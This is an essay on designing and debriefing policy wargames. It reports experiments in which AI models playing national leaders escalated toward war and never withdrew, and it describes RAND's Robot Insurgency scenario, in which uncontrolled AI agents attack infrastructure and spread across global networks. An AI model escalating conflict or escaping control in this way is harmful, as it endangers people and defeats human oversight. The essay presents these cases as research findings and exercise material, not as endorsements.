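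CSIS found no statistically significant difference in players' first-round responses, the parts of Purple's military networks they wanted to attack, or their ratings of nuclear risk. In the third round, however, players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks. CSIS concludes that the results contradict the view that AI makes crises more dangerous.

A game with 29 players is too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 people on each side, a comparison of two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is very large, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Players in one room also heard the same discussion, so their answers were not fully independent. The third-round result needs caution too, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If none of the effects were real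 and the comparisons were independent, six tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time. CSIS asks for more players, more non-Americans and more versions of the game. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analyses a series of games on cyber weaknesses in nuclear command that had twenty times as many players but took years to run.

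An experiment is usually the wrong design for a sponsor that wants officials to see a problem differently, because players have to choose from a menu so that analysts can count their answers. The river town is too small to complete a well-controlled comparison, so it would get more from two free-flowing games.

### AI systems as players

AI language models seem to offer a way to fix the shortage of runs, because they can play hundreds of games in a few hours. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025. That month, the National Security Institute at George Mason University also tested an AI system as the enemy in a game about the Arctic.

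*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, customised only with a detailed prompt. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day. In each turn the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then produce a single national decision. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged media footage. Some of the attachés then wanted to press on, while others urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument.

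The AI was therefore good at producing dilemmas, but experts on Russia found it less convincing as Russia because it was measured and logical throughout. It never made a direct nuclear threat or used private messages between leaders to apply pressure. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than its leader's personality. Participants also found the AI's reasons hard to follow, which matters in a game about reading an enemy's intentions. A more recent model might play better, but it would still reflect the instructions someone wrote for it, just as a human player reflects a role sheet.

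In other experiments, AI players have not been cautious. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Some of the escalation came from one of Payne's rules, under which random accidents occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one.

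Changing the rules can greatly change the results. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games between copies of four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games. When the players could communicate, the figure fell to 42.5%, and when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, it rose to 100%. Human players of Intelligence Rising also tended to break agreements near the end.

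The cause of the escalation is still in dispute. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, suspect the design of the games in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their own game, two AI-run nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and say the results can't settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether players have set goals and whether they choose moves from a menu.

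League and Dawson also explain why a large number of AI runs can mislead. Weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale gives a very precise wrong answer. A thousand runs of one model have the same problem, because each run contains the same bias. If an outcome never appeared in those runs, the upper limit on its probability would be 0.3%, but that limit would apply only to that model with that prompt, not to human leaders.

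The CIA has tried a more modest use of AI, as an assistant to human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game that the agency designed with In-Q-Tel, which develops technology for it. Six people each chose an assistant with a fixed temperament, such as a pacifist, an aggressor or a strategist, and worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey (which must mean three out of four, since only six people played) said that the assistant had suggested an option they had not considered. This is still a sensible role for AI under deep uncertainty, because the assistant does not decide what happens and players can reject its strange suggestions. The assistants had biases too. In testing, a small model kept recommending diplomacy even when its assigned character should have opposed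 it.

### AI systems as judges

Snow Globe can also write injects and decide outcomes, and a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2025–26 academic year. Faster adjudication helps because players lose interest while umpires confer. An AI judge can also respond to moves the rules don't cover. Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up is useful, since adjudicating an open-ended game means inventing plausible consequences.

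Epstein tested how consistent AI judges are by having them rejudge 378 moves from nine scripted games, using the same die rolls. Players in those games had stated their own odds of success. In one example, a player gave a move a 60% chance, which under the game's rules meant reaching 9 on a twenty-sided die, with a bonus of 2 for the arguments and resources behind the move. The die showed 10, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 with no bonus, so the move failed on the same roll.

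The judges were less consistent when they could set the target themselves. On a second run, Claude Opus 5 changed the result of 15.9% of moves and Gemini 13.5%. When they could only adjust the rulebook's target, the figures were 2.9% and 6.1%. Consistent rulings aren't necessarily correct, and Epstein did not try to measure which ones were. But a group that lost when the judge set the target might have won if the facilitator had run the judge again.

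An organiser who checks only the success rate could easily miss these reversals. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. The spread of the panel's views, which Mouat recommends recording among human players, did not show which rulings were fragile.

A facilitator who uses an AI judge should give it a rule to start from and ask for its reasons. For a move that could decide the game, the facilitator can ask for the ruling three times before announcing it. If the answers differ, the players can argue the case themselves.

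## Drawing out hidden assumptions in the debrief

When the river town's game ends, the councillors know whether the riverbank held, but they may not know why they expected it to. Each decision rested on beliefs about the river, the insurer and the families, and people seldom state beliefs that seem obvious to them. The debrief is the time to draw out these beliefs.

### How play exposes an assumption

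Suppose the council votes in the first turn to raise the flood bank by half a metre now and another half metre in five years. The plan works only if families can insure their houses until the bank is finished, but nobody mentions this. In the second turn, the player acting for the insurer announces that the firm will stop covering houses behind unfinished banks. In the debrief, the facilitator asks what the council was counting on, and a councillor says, "We thought the insurer would wait for us." The town can now check that belief by ringing a real insurer.

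An exercise reveals a hidden assumption when a player relies on it, another player challenges it, and someone names it in the debrief. A player who only says "it depends" has not relied on any assumption. If the insurer never objects, the councillors' belief goes untested, and if nobody names that belief afterwards, they may remember only that the insurer was difficult.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in games about Berlin in the early 1960s, described one of them in GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*. The NATO allies had agreed that a crisis would go through stages and had decided in advance what to do in the first three. American, British, French and German players tested the procedure. After two and a half days, they all agreed that its main effect had been to replace the argument about what to do next with an argument about which stage they were in. The plan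 had assumed that the allies would recognise each stage when they reached it. A committee could have missed this when reviewing the plan, because the problem appeared only when people had to use it.

An opposing team can also expose an assumption. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes the team that played the communist side in a 1962 game about Vietnam. Its aim was "to win even though it might take years", while the American team seemed to want only to avoid losing. A limited war makes sense if the enemy is likely to tire first, but the communist team was prepared to fight for years. People may still hold an assumption after it has been named, as the response to the Sigma games showed.

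### Surprises and shared blind spots

Schelling thought games could reveal things that solitary analysis could not. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *A person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he accepted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he thought analysts could in principle reach the same insights by other means. He made one exception, which he called an impossibility theorem. It states that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

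This is true almost by definition, since anything on the list has already occurred to its writer. It shows that planners need other people, but those people could just read the plan and criticise it. Schelling had given a better reason for playing a game in a 1964 exchange with a critic named Levine, summarised on the blog A Horse of Peas (2007). He defined a game as having at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Such groups can bluff, misunderstand each other and be unsure what the other side has already decided. A single team working together can't produce these situations. He compared the problem to hiding a face in a picture, because the artist can't tell how hard the face is to find without showing the picture to somebody else. Similarly, the council can't tell how convincing its promise to finish the bank sounds to an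 insurer.

RAND's AGI exercises mostly lack this feature because all the players sit on one committee and receive the same briefing. Players can surprise one another by disagreeing, but a development that surprises the whole group can only come from the script.

Using separate teams doesn't expose an assumption that all the teams share. In Schelling's Berlin games, the organisers gave both sides false information to provoke aggressive moves, but it rarely worked. Schelling told GBH that high-level American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in a game, and expected the Soviets to be just as cautious. American officials and their allies also played the Soviet side, so if the real Soviet leaders had been more reckless, the games would not have shown it.

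Comparing players with different training can reveal hidden assumptions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes RAND's first political-military games in the 1950s, which grew out of a dispute between its mathematicians and its social scientists. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who watched only one group might have thought its choice was the natural one. An organiser who suspects a shared blind spot can run the same game with people from another profession and compare the first decisions.

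### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how much can depend on one belief. The players advise the president after a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

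Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs discussed who was behind the attack, and that their answer determined the response they wanted.

| Suspected author | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
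| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its help with a network shutdown in the same week. A player who recommends mobilising has therefore decided who is responsible for the crisis, even if the player never says so. RAND's players stated their beliefs because the scenario left open who was responsible. In a real crisis, a recommendation might reach the president without the belief behind it. A facilitator can guard against this by asking the supporters of each response who they think is responsible.

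The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" may be too strong, because isolating a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it. The players also asked for estimates of the wider social and economic effects of their emergency measures.

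A less visible assumption was that communications would still work. In the second turn, all four groups wanted responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group is recorded as pointing out that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this. A sponsor who ran the exercise only once would probably have missed this assumption. Once one group has found an assumption, the facilitator can raise it in the debrief of every later group that misses it.

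The four groups differed a good deal in experience.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

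Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. Comparing the runs could have shown whether officials and analysts rely on different assumptions. But Smith and colleagues usually attribute findings to "participants" in one, two or all of the exercises, without identifying the run. Readers can't tell, for example, whether officials or analysts noticed the problem with communications.

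The findings also depend on two rounds of judgement. A notetaker at each session recorded the issues players struggled with and the capabilities and plans they seemed to need, including needs their discussion only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the exercises then went through the notes to decide which judgements had mattered most. Smith and colleagues do not describe a check by an independent reader.

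The notetakers' headings can also hide mistaken beliefs, because none of them covers beliefs in the way "capabilities" covers a need for backup communications. In the first turn, the players weighed military options that could deter or defeat a hostile state. In the second, they faced an attacker that did not communicate and whose goals they had to guess. This cast doubt on the belief that threats could influence the attacker, but the report lists this doubt as a need for "psychological analysis" of a rogue AI's intentions. The request is reasonable, but an official would learn more from seeing it alongside the belief.

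### Assumption-based planning

Planners can also look for assumptions on paper, before or after an exercise. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. It defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. An assumption is important if those plans or operations would change significantly if it turned out to be false. Many assumptions fail this test. The army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces, but this assumption was not important, because its plans would have stayed the same if it fought alone on some occasion. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, which was important because the plan would have been in serious trouble without them.

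Dewar and colleagues went through a 1990 draft of the army's future doctrine, interviewed its writers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the draft and eight unstated. Among the examples it prints, the RAND team considers only the unstated assumptions arguably important. Planners may well have examined their stated assumptions more carefully than their unstated ones.

Some assumptions go unstated because nobody has noticed them, and play is good at revealing these. Others are what Dewar and colleagues call suppressed, such as the assumption that there would still be a separate army in 15 years. Players may know about these but avoid raising them, so the facilitator may do better to collect them on anonymous cards.

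The next steps are to find the important assumptions that could fail within the planning period and to prepare for that. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is weakening. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true (or, if its failure would be welcome, to make it fail), and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the two actions with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour to lend you another is a hedging action. The river town could shape its assumption by negotiating a five-year agreement with the insurer, and hedge by setting aside money for families who lose their cover.

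The backcast at the end of some RAND exercises can produce both shaping actions, which aim to prevent the crisis, and hedging actions, which prepare to limit the damage. It can also expose assumptions players made during the crisis. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines. In two runs, a backcast led them to discuss building shutdown switches into many kinds of networked products in advance, and they raised concerns about security and civil rights. Using the switches in an attack would require people to accept them years earlier.

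Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for hedging actions by inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. This is also a good way to write the next game's scenario. Dewar notes that organisations often find it hard to relate outside consultants' scenarios to their own plans, while scenarios built on their own broken assumptions are relevant from the start.

The evidence for the method is mostly the experience of the people who developed it. Dewar says it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented. He describes a manufacturing company whose plans in 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback when RAND's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar concludes that the company was not fully prepared for the downturn, though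 it was not a complete surprise. Dewar and colleagues also admit that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption.

### A debrief the river town could run

The town can combine the two approaches in about 45 minutes. Each player writes a first decision on a card at the end of the first turn, before hearing any more news, because by the debrief they will know how the story went and may remember doubts they never had. Schelling similarly said of the hidden face that once someone has seen it, "it is awfully hard to recapture your innocence".

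The facilitator returns the cards at the start of the debrief, and each player fills in the other four lines alone.

| Line on the card | What a councillor might write |
|---|---|
| My first decision | Raise the bank by half a metre now and the rest in five years |
| What had to be true for it to work | Families can insure their houses until the bank is finished |
| What would have changed my mind | A letter from the insurer saying that cover will end next year |
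| What to watch for | The first refused renewal behind the old bank |
| Who follows up, and by when | The finance officer asks the three largest insurers and reports to the council in March |

The second line is the hardest because players tend to give their reasons, such as "the river is rising", instead of the conditions their decision depended on. The facilitator can apply Dewar's test of importance to a player's vote by asking, "If this were false, would you still have voted the same way?" A player who says yes should cross the line out and try again.

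Each player then reads their card aloud, and the others add any conditions the writer missed. The insurer will probably spot some that no councillor would. All the teams should be present, because each may have a different idea of what happened. Schneider says in a Hoover Institution video that both sides thought they had won the Berlin crisis game played at Camp David in September 1961.

Next, the group picks the three or four assumptions that matter most and could plausibly fail during the next twenty years. For each, it agrees on a sign of failure that two people would read the same way, such as a refused renewal, which the town can record. "Public opinion" is too vague. The group then chooses someone to follow up.

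The British government's experience shows why this last step matters. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a 2016 exercise called Cygnus found worryingly large gaps in the country's readiness, and that officials intended to update their plans by 2018. By June 2020, they had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) follows its section on the value of pandemic exercises with one headed "A lack of action". Civil Service World's *Groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* (2024) reports that the inquiry also found that turnover among ministers and civil servants had weakened the government's memory of past exercises. The card should therefore assign the follow-up to a post as well as a named person, so that it passes to the next holder.

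Afterwards, the town should show its list to someone who did not play, perhaps a councillor from another river town, as an easy check for blind spots that all the players share. Dewar suggests presenting such a list with the caveat that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions "we could think of". He says that newcomers often add something that seems obvious to them, and that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions.

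### What studies of debriefing have found

Debriefs improve performance in training, on average. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 teams or individuals and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, compared with no debrief or with performance beforehand. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team or person did better than about 75% of the comparison group. The paper calls this a 25% improvement, but its percentages match a rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25% increase in scores. Without three unusually large results, the effect was 0.54 standard deviations. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes.

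In these results, the effect was 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, although only two samples had no facilitator. Effects were larger in studies that relied on people's ratings (1.07) than in those with objective measures (0.58). *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), a later review of 61 studies, found an overall effect of 0.79.

Results vary widely around these averages. Australian Catholic University (ACU) gives the first review a modest quality rating because its studies varied in both quality and results. Many of those studies also did not assign people to debriefs at random. ACU rates the second review lower, partly because the review's checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes, gave mixed results. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a master's thesis by Cradick (2014),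 found that structured reviews did not improve the performance of student discussion groups.

A policy exercise may have more in common with those discussion groups than with most of the research. In the first review, 28 of the 46 samples came from medicine, and 40 involved simulated tasks. A medical team can usually find out what good performance would have been and try again next week. The river council votes on its bank once, and nobody knows the right answer. The research is a good reason to hold a debrief with a capable facilitator, but it does not show that debriefs uncover hidden assumptions. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only measures of performance. Studies of tabletop exercises help little because they seldom follow participants afterwards. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*,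 found 13 studies of mass-casualty exercises, only two of which measured whether people later behaved differently.

### Signs of a failed debrief

The easiest failure to recognise is a debrief in which senior guests thank the organisers, say how realistic the event was, and leave. General questions encourage this. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US government's healthcare quality agency, suggests asking what the team did well and what it could improve. After a game about an unfamiliar problem, such questions mostly produce comments on how well the group worked together. If nobody mentions a decision they would now make differently during the debrief, the facilitator should go back to the cards.

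A debrief has also failed if it lists only needs that everyone knew about before the game. The Robot Insurgency players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. These requests are reasonable, but a competent official could have made them without playing. Before the first turn, facilitators can have players write down what the government needs, then cross those items off the final list after the game. Whatever remains, such as secure communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, is more likely to have come from play.

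Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic* reports that repeated British exercises had found shortages of protective equipment, testing, contact tracing and spare hospital capacity. Finding these shortages again in another exercise would have been of little use. Participants should have used the debrief to ask why nobody had acted on the last report, because an assumption about money or responsibility may have been the obstacle.

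The most damaging mistake in a debrief is to record agreement and leave out the people who disagreed. Levine warned in the 1964 exchange that people will often treat a game's result as settled advice if its wording allows it. Smith and colleagues avoided this mistake on one question. In two runs, players argued about whether the government should ask the public to help fight the rogue AI, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Some wanted something like wartime civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Smith and colleagues report both views and the lack of consensus. Their account would be more useful if it included how many players took each side and what each side believed about the machines.

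## Checking that an exercise does not push one conclusion

The main objection to using exercises under deep uncertainty is that playing through one future can make it feel likely without any evidence that it is. Suppose the half-metre bank fails in the river town's game and forty houses flood. The councillors spend the rest of the afternoon facing angry residents and an insurer who wants to leave, and they go home more worried about floods than they were that morning. But they have learned nothing new about the river, because the designer chose the odds and a die produced the flood.

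Supporters of wargaming also think games persuade. According to PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a short guide from the Hoover Institution, senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played, and vivid results can sway them far more than a model does. This can help a sponsor who wants officials to notice a neglected problem, but a badly chosen scenario can be just as persuasive as a good one.

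### Vivid stories and probability

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning an upcoming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season match, but had no such effect on their predictions of its season record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference. Carroll suggests that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

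The effect was therefore not universal even in Carroll's own two experiments, neither of which involved an exercise. It could well be larger in an exercise, because players spend hours taking part in a story while other people react to them.

Detail can distort judgement too. The chance that two things both happen can never exceed the chance that one of them happens:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ P(B).

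Only some floods, for example, are caused by earthquakes. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely an outcome was to occur in 1983, and asked others about the same outcome with a cause attached. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
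| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same congress | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still judged the invasion and the suspension together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

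Each detail that helps players to act also makes the exact story less likely. A story with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier steps have happened, has only a 33% chance of happening in full.

A vivid story can also make people overlook dangers it leaves out. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a chain of likely steps than when it could come about in many unlikely ways, even if both outcomes are equally probable. The town's councillors may remember the future council's refusal and forget that the staged plan could also fail because the builder goes bankrupt, the pumps break or the soil is too soft.

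Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### How organisers steer a result

Organisers can push a conclusion without lying. Suppose a construction firm that wants to sell the town a levee pays for the game. It can choose a scenario in which the great flood arrives in the first turn. It can offer the players a high levee, a low levee or nothing, and leave out the staged plan. It can have the half-metre bank fail on a roll of 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 4. Afterwards, it can tell the local newspaper only about the run in which the most houses flooded.

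PolicyEd reports that organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the controllers constrained the Red team until Blue was sure to win. Honest designers can also steer a game toward one conclusion without noticing, because they usually write scenarios about what already worries them and offer the responses their own profession would consider.

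### A wargame about the Baltic states

In *Preparing for War*, Cindy Regnier of the University of Liège studies how a wargame can make military preparation look like the only answer. Her case is a game that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015 about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, in which about 20 players commanded NATO's forces and about 10 commanded Russia's. The Russian side consistently won, reaching the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital, Tallinn or Riga, within 36 to 60 hours of simulated war. RAND concluded that NATO needed about seven brigades in the region, three of them heavily armoured.

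Regnier argues that the game favoured military preparation in three ways. Its story repeated fears already common among security experts, though other experts disputed some of them. Its design left out most alternatives to more troops, and its publicity gave it the authority of a scientific experiment.

The argument about design is the most important. Players could not make political or diplomatic moves, and the war stayed in the Baltic region and involved no nuclear weapons. The game tested whether NATO could stop an invasion on the spot (deterrence by denial), not whether the threat of retaliation elsewhere would keep Russia from attacking (deterrence by punishment). Players could therefore discover that NATO had too few troops, but not that something other than troops might help. RAND ran the game 24 times, with different players and in different places, but repetition could not correct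 this because every version lacked the same options.

Critics also questioned Russia's assumed motive. RAND's designers wrote that Russia's goal was to divide NATO by showing that it could not protect its most exposed members. In War on the Rocks, the analyst Michael Kofman replied that conquering three countries for that purpose made little sense, and that the structure of such scenarios "can lead to radically different conclusions" about the right American response. The Federation of American Scientists described analysts and officials who cited RAND's scenario to support their own argument for new kinds of nuclear capability.

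The designers had good answers to some of this. Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues' *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016) replied to Kofman that the point of the games was to "explore, develop, test, and refine concepts", using their best understanding of both sides' forces (quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming the Defense of the Baltics*, 2016). They preferred denial to punishment because Russian leaders might not believe that NATO would carry out a threat once the Baltic states had fallen. Regnier's account is also evidence against the idea that they fixed the result. The researchers first guessed that NATO would easily win, and they changed the game when players suggested using Sweden as a base. They were also open enough about their methods for Regnier to reconstruct the game from published sources and an interview.

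The game was a reasonable way to test whether the forces then in place could hold the capitals, but people went wrong when they treated the result as settling what NATO should do. In February 2016 a member of a US House committee asked General Philip Breedlove, NATO's top military commander, how to meet RAND's recommendations. Breedlove replied that a study's findings are "tied a lot to how you've been given the problem".

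The game's influence on policy is hard to judge. In 2016 NATO decided to send four multinational battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, far fewer troops than the seven brigades RAND had recommended. Regnier calls direct influence on that decision "elusive". The Baltic governments had been asking for more troops before the game, and Latvia's defence minister said NATO already knew about the weakness. It is easier to support Regnier's more modest claim that the game gave people who wanted more troops a convenient authority to cite.

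### AI companies rehearse a disaster

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, as Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. They expect the public and politicians to turn against them, and assume Democrats will gain from the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down.

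Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on a race to educate members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the policies that leaders will turn to after a disaster. Congress was already nervous. A month earlier, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, had described its reaction to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. When Anthropic and OpenAI raised the alarm that September, ABC News asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

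Sean Lawson, who has written about cybersecurity politics for years, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that the companies are reusing a script from thirty years of American cyber policy. In that script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the event unless the story frightens it into acting sooner. News media, he says, then treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the threat. His many examples include a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver, a televised one called Cyber ShockWave, and one of RAND's "Day After" studies from 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the actual war with Iran, he writes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

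Lawson compares these exercises to content marketing, company research that also serves to sell something, and says their intended audience is Congress. He had already called such scenarios unrealistic in an earlier Mercatus Center essay, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*. Johansmeyer (2025) supports part of his case. The study compared past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. Cyberattacks had caused some blackouts, but these were less severe and easier to fix than people had feared.

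This record is a good reason to doubt a scenario that moves quickly from a cyberattack to social collapse. It is a weaker guide to attacks by AI agents, because it includes so few of them. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, which is a serious crime but much less severe than a city losing its water supply. People disagree about whether the past thirty years are still a good guide, and neither a list of failed predictions nor a rehearsal can settle which model is right. A scenario that serves a company's interests can still describe a real danger.

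The companies can reply that rehearsing a crisis implies only that it is possible. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Preparation can also be useful in many futures. A list of whom to call when the power fails helps whether the cause is a rogue AI, a foreign army or a storm. Lawson accepts that planning ahead is important, and quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable.

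The reply that a crisis "could happen" is a sound argument for cheap preparations. On average, a measure is worth its cost when the chance of the crisis is greater than the cost divided by the saving. Suppose a river town can spend 1 million on emergency pumps that would save 50 million in a flood. The pumps are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 2%, so councillors who put the chance at 5% and at 60% can both vote for them. A measure that costs 40 million and also saves 50 million is worth buying only if the chance is above 80%, so showing that a flood could happen is not enough to justify it.

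A company can therefore defend a rehearsal of its own emergency response without saying how likely the emergency is. It cannot use the same defence when it asks Congress to pass or reject a costly law. Many industry insiders also told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, and they need evidence for that forecast from outside the exercise.

### Checks and how they fail

Five checks can reduce the risk that the scenario determines the conclusion, and all of them are cheap enough for the river town. No check will make an exercise neutral, because someone always has to choose the scenario.

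The first check is to play two contrasting scenarios. In one, the future council refuses to raise the levee and a major flood follows. In the other, the river stays calm for twenty years while repayments on an expensive levee force the town to close its swimming pool and two schools. If players recommend buying the reserved land in both, the recommendation doesn't depend on the flood. If they want to raise the levee after the first scenario and do nothing after the second, their recommendation depends mostly on the scenario. Half the groups should start with the calm river, in case the scenario played first has more influence.

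This check fails when both scenarios share the disputed assumption. In February 2016, CNAS (2016) took about 50 people through three scenarios for the Nordic and Baltic region over two days. Two were "hybrid" scenarios and one was a conventional war. This was more variety than RAND's game offered, but all three involved Russian aggression. The check also fails when the second scenario is so dull or silly that nobody takes it seriously. Contrasting scenarios can also win a sponsor less attention. Regnier found that the CNAS exercise, which offered insights but no strict recommendations, had less influence among defence officials than RAND's.

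Organisers should also publish their assumptions and note which way each one pushes the result. For the Baltic game, the first note might be that leaving out political moves makes troops look more important. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) compared RAND's later Baltic exercises with the real war. They stress that designers need to explain to players and later readers why they made their assumptions and what those assumptions imply.

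Publishing a list of assumptions does not help if people repeat the result without it. RAND described its method openly, but people repeated the number of hours Russia would need. In May 2015 the chairman of NATO's Military Committee was already warning that Russia could take the Baltics in 48 hours. It is safest to state the main assumption in the same sentence as the result, as in "With the forces of 2015 and no threat of retaliation elsewhere, Russia reached the capitals within 60 hours." A list also omits whatever the designers took for granted.

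The facilitator can also record players' probability estimates before the first turn and after the debrief, both for the main event in the scenario and for one or two events that play no part in it. If the average estimate for a major flood rises from 10% to 40% while the others don't change, the facilitator should ask what the players learned that would convince someone who had not played. Hearing the insurer explain why it would leave is a reason to change an estimate of the insurer's behaviour, but finding the exercise realistic is not a reason to think a flood is more likely.

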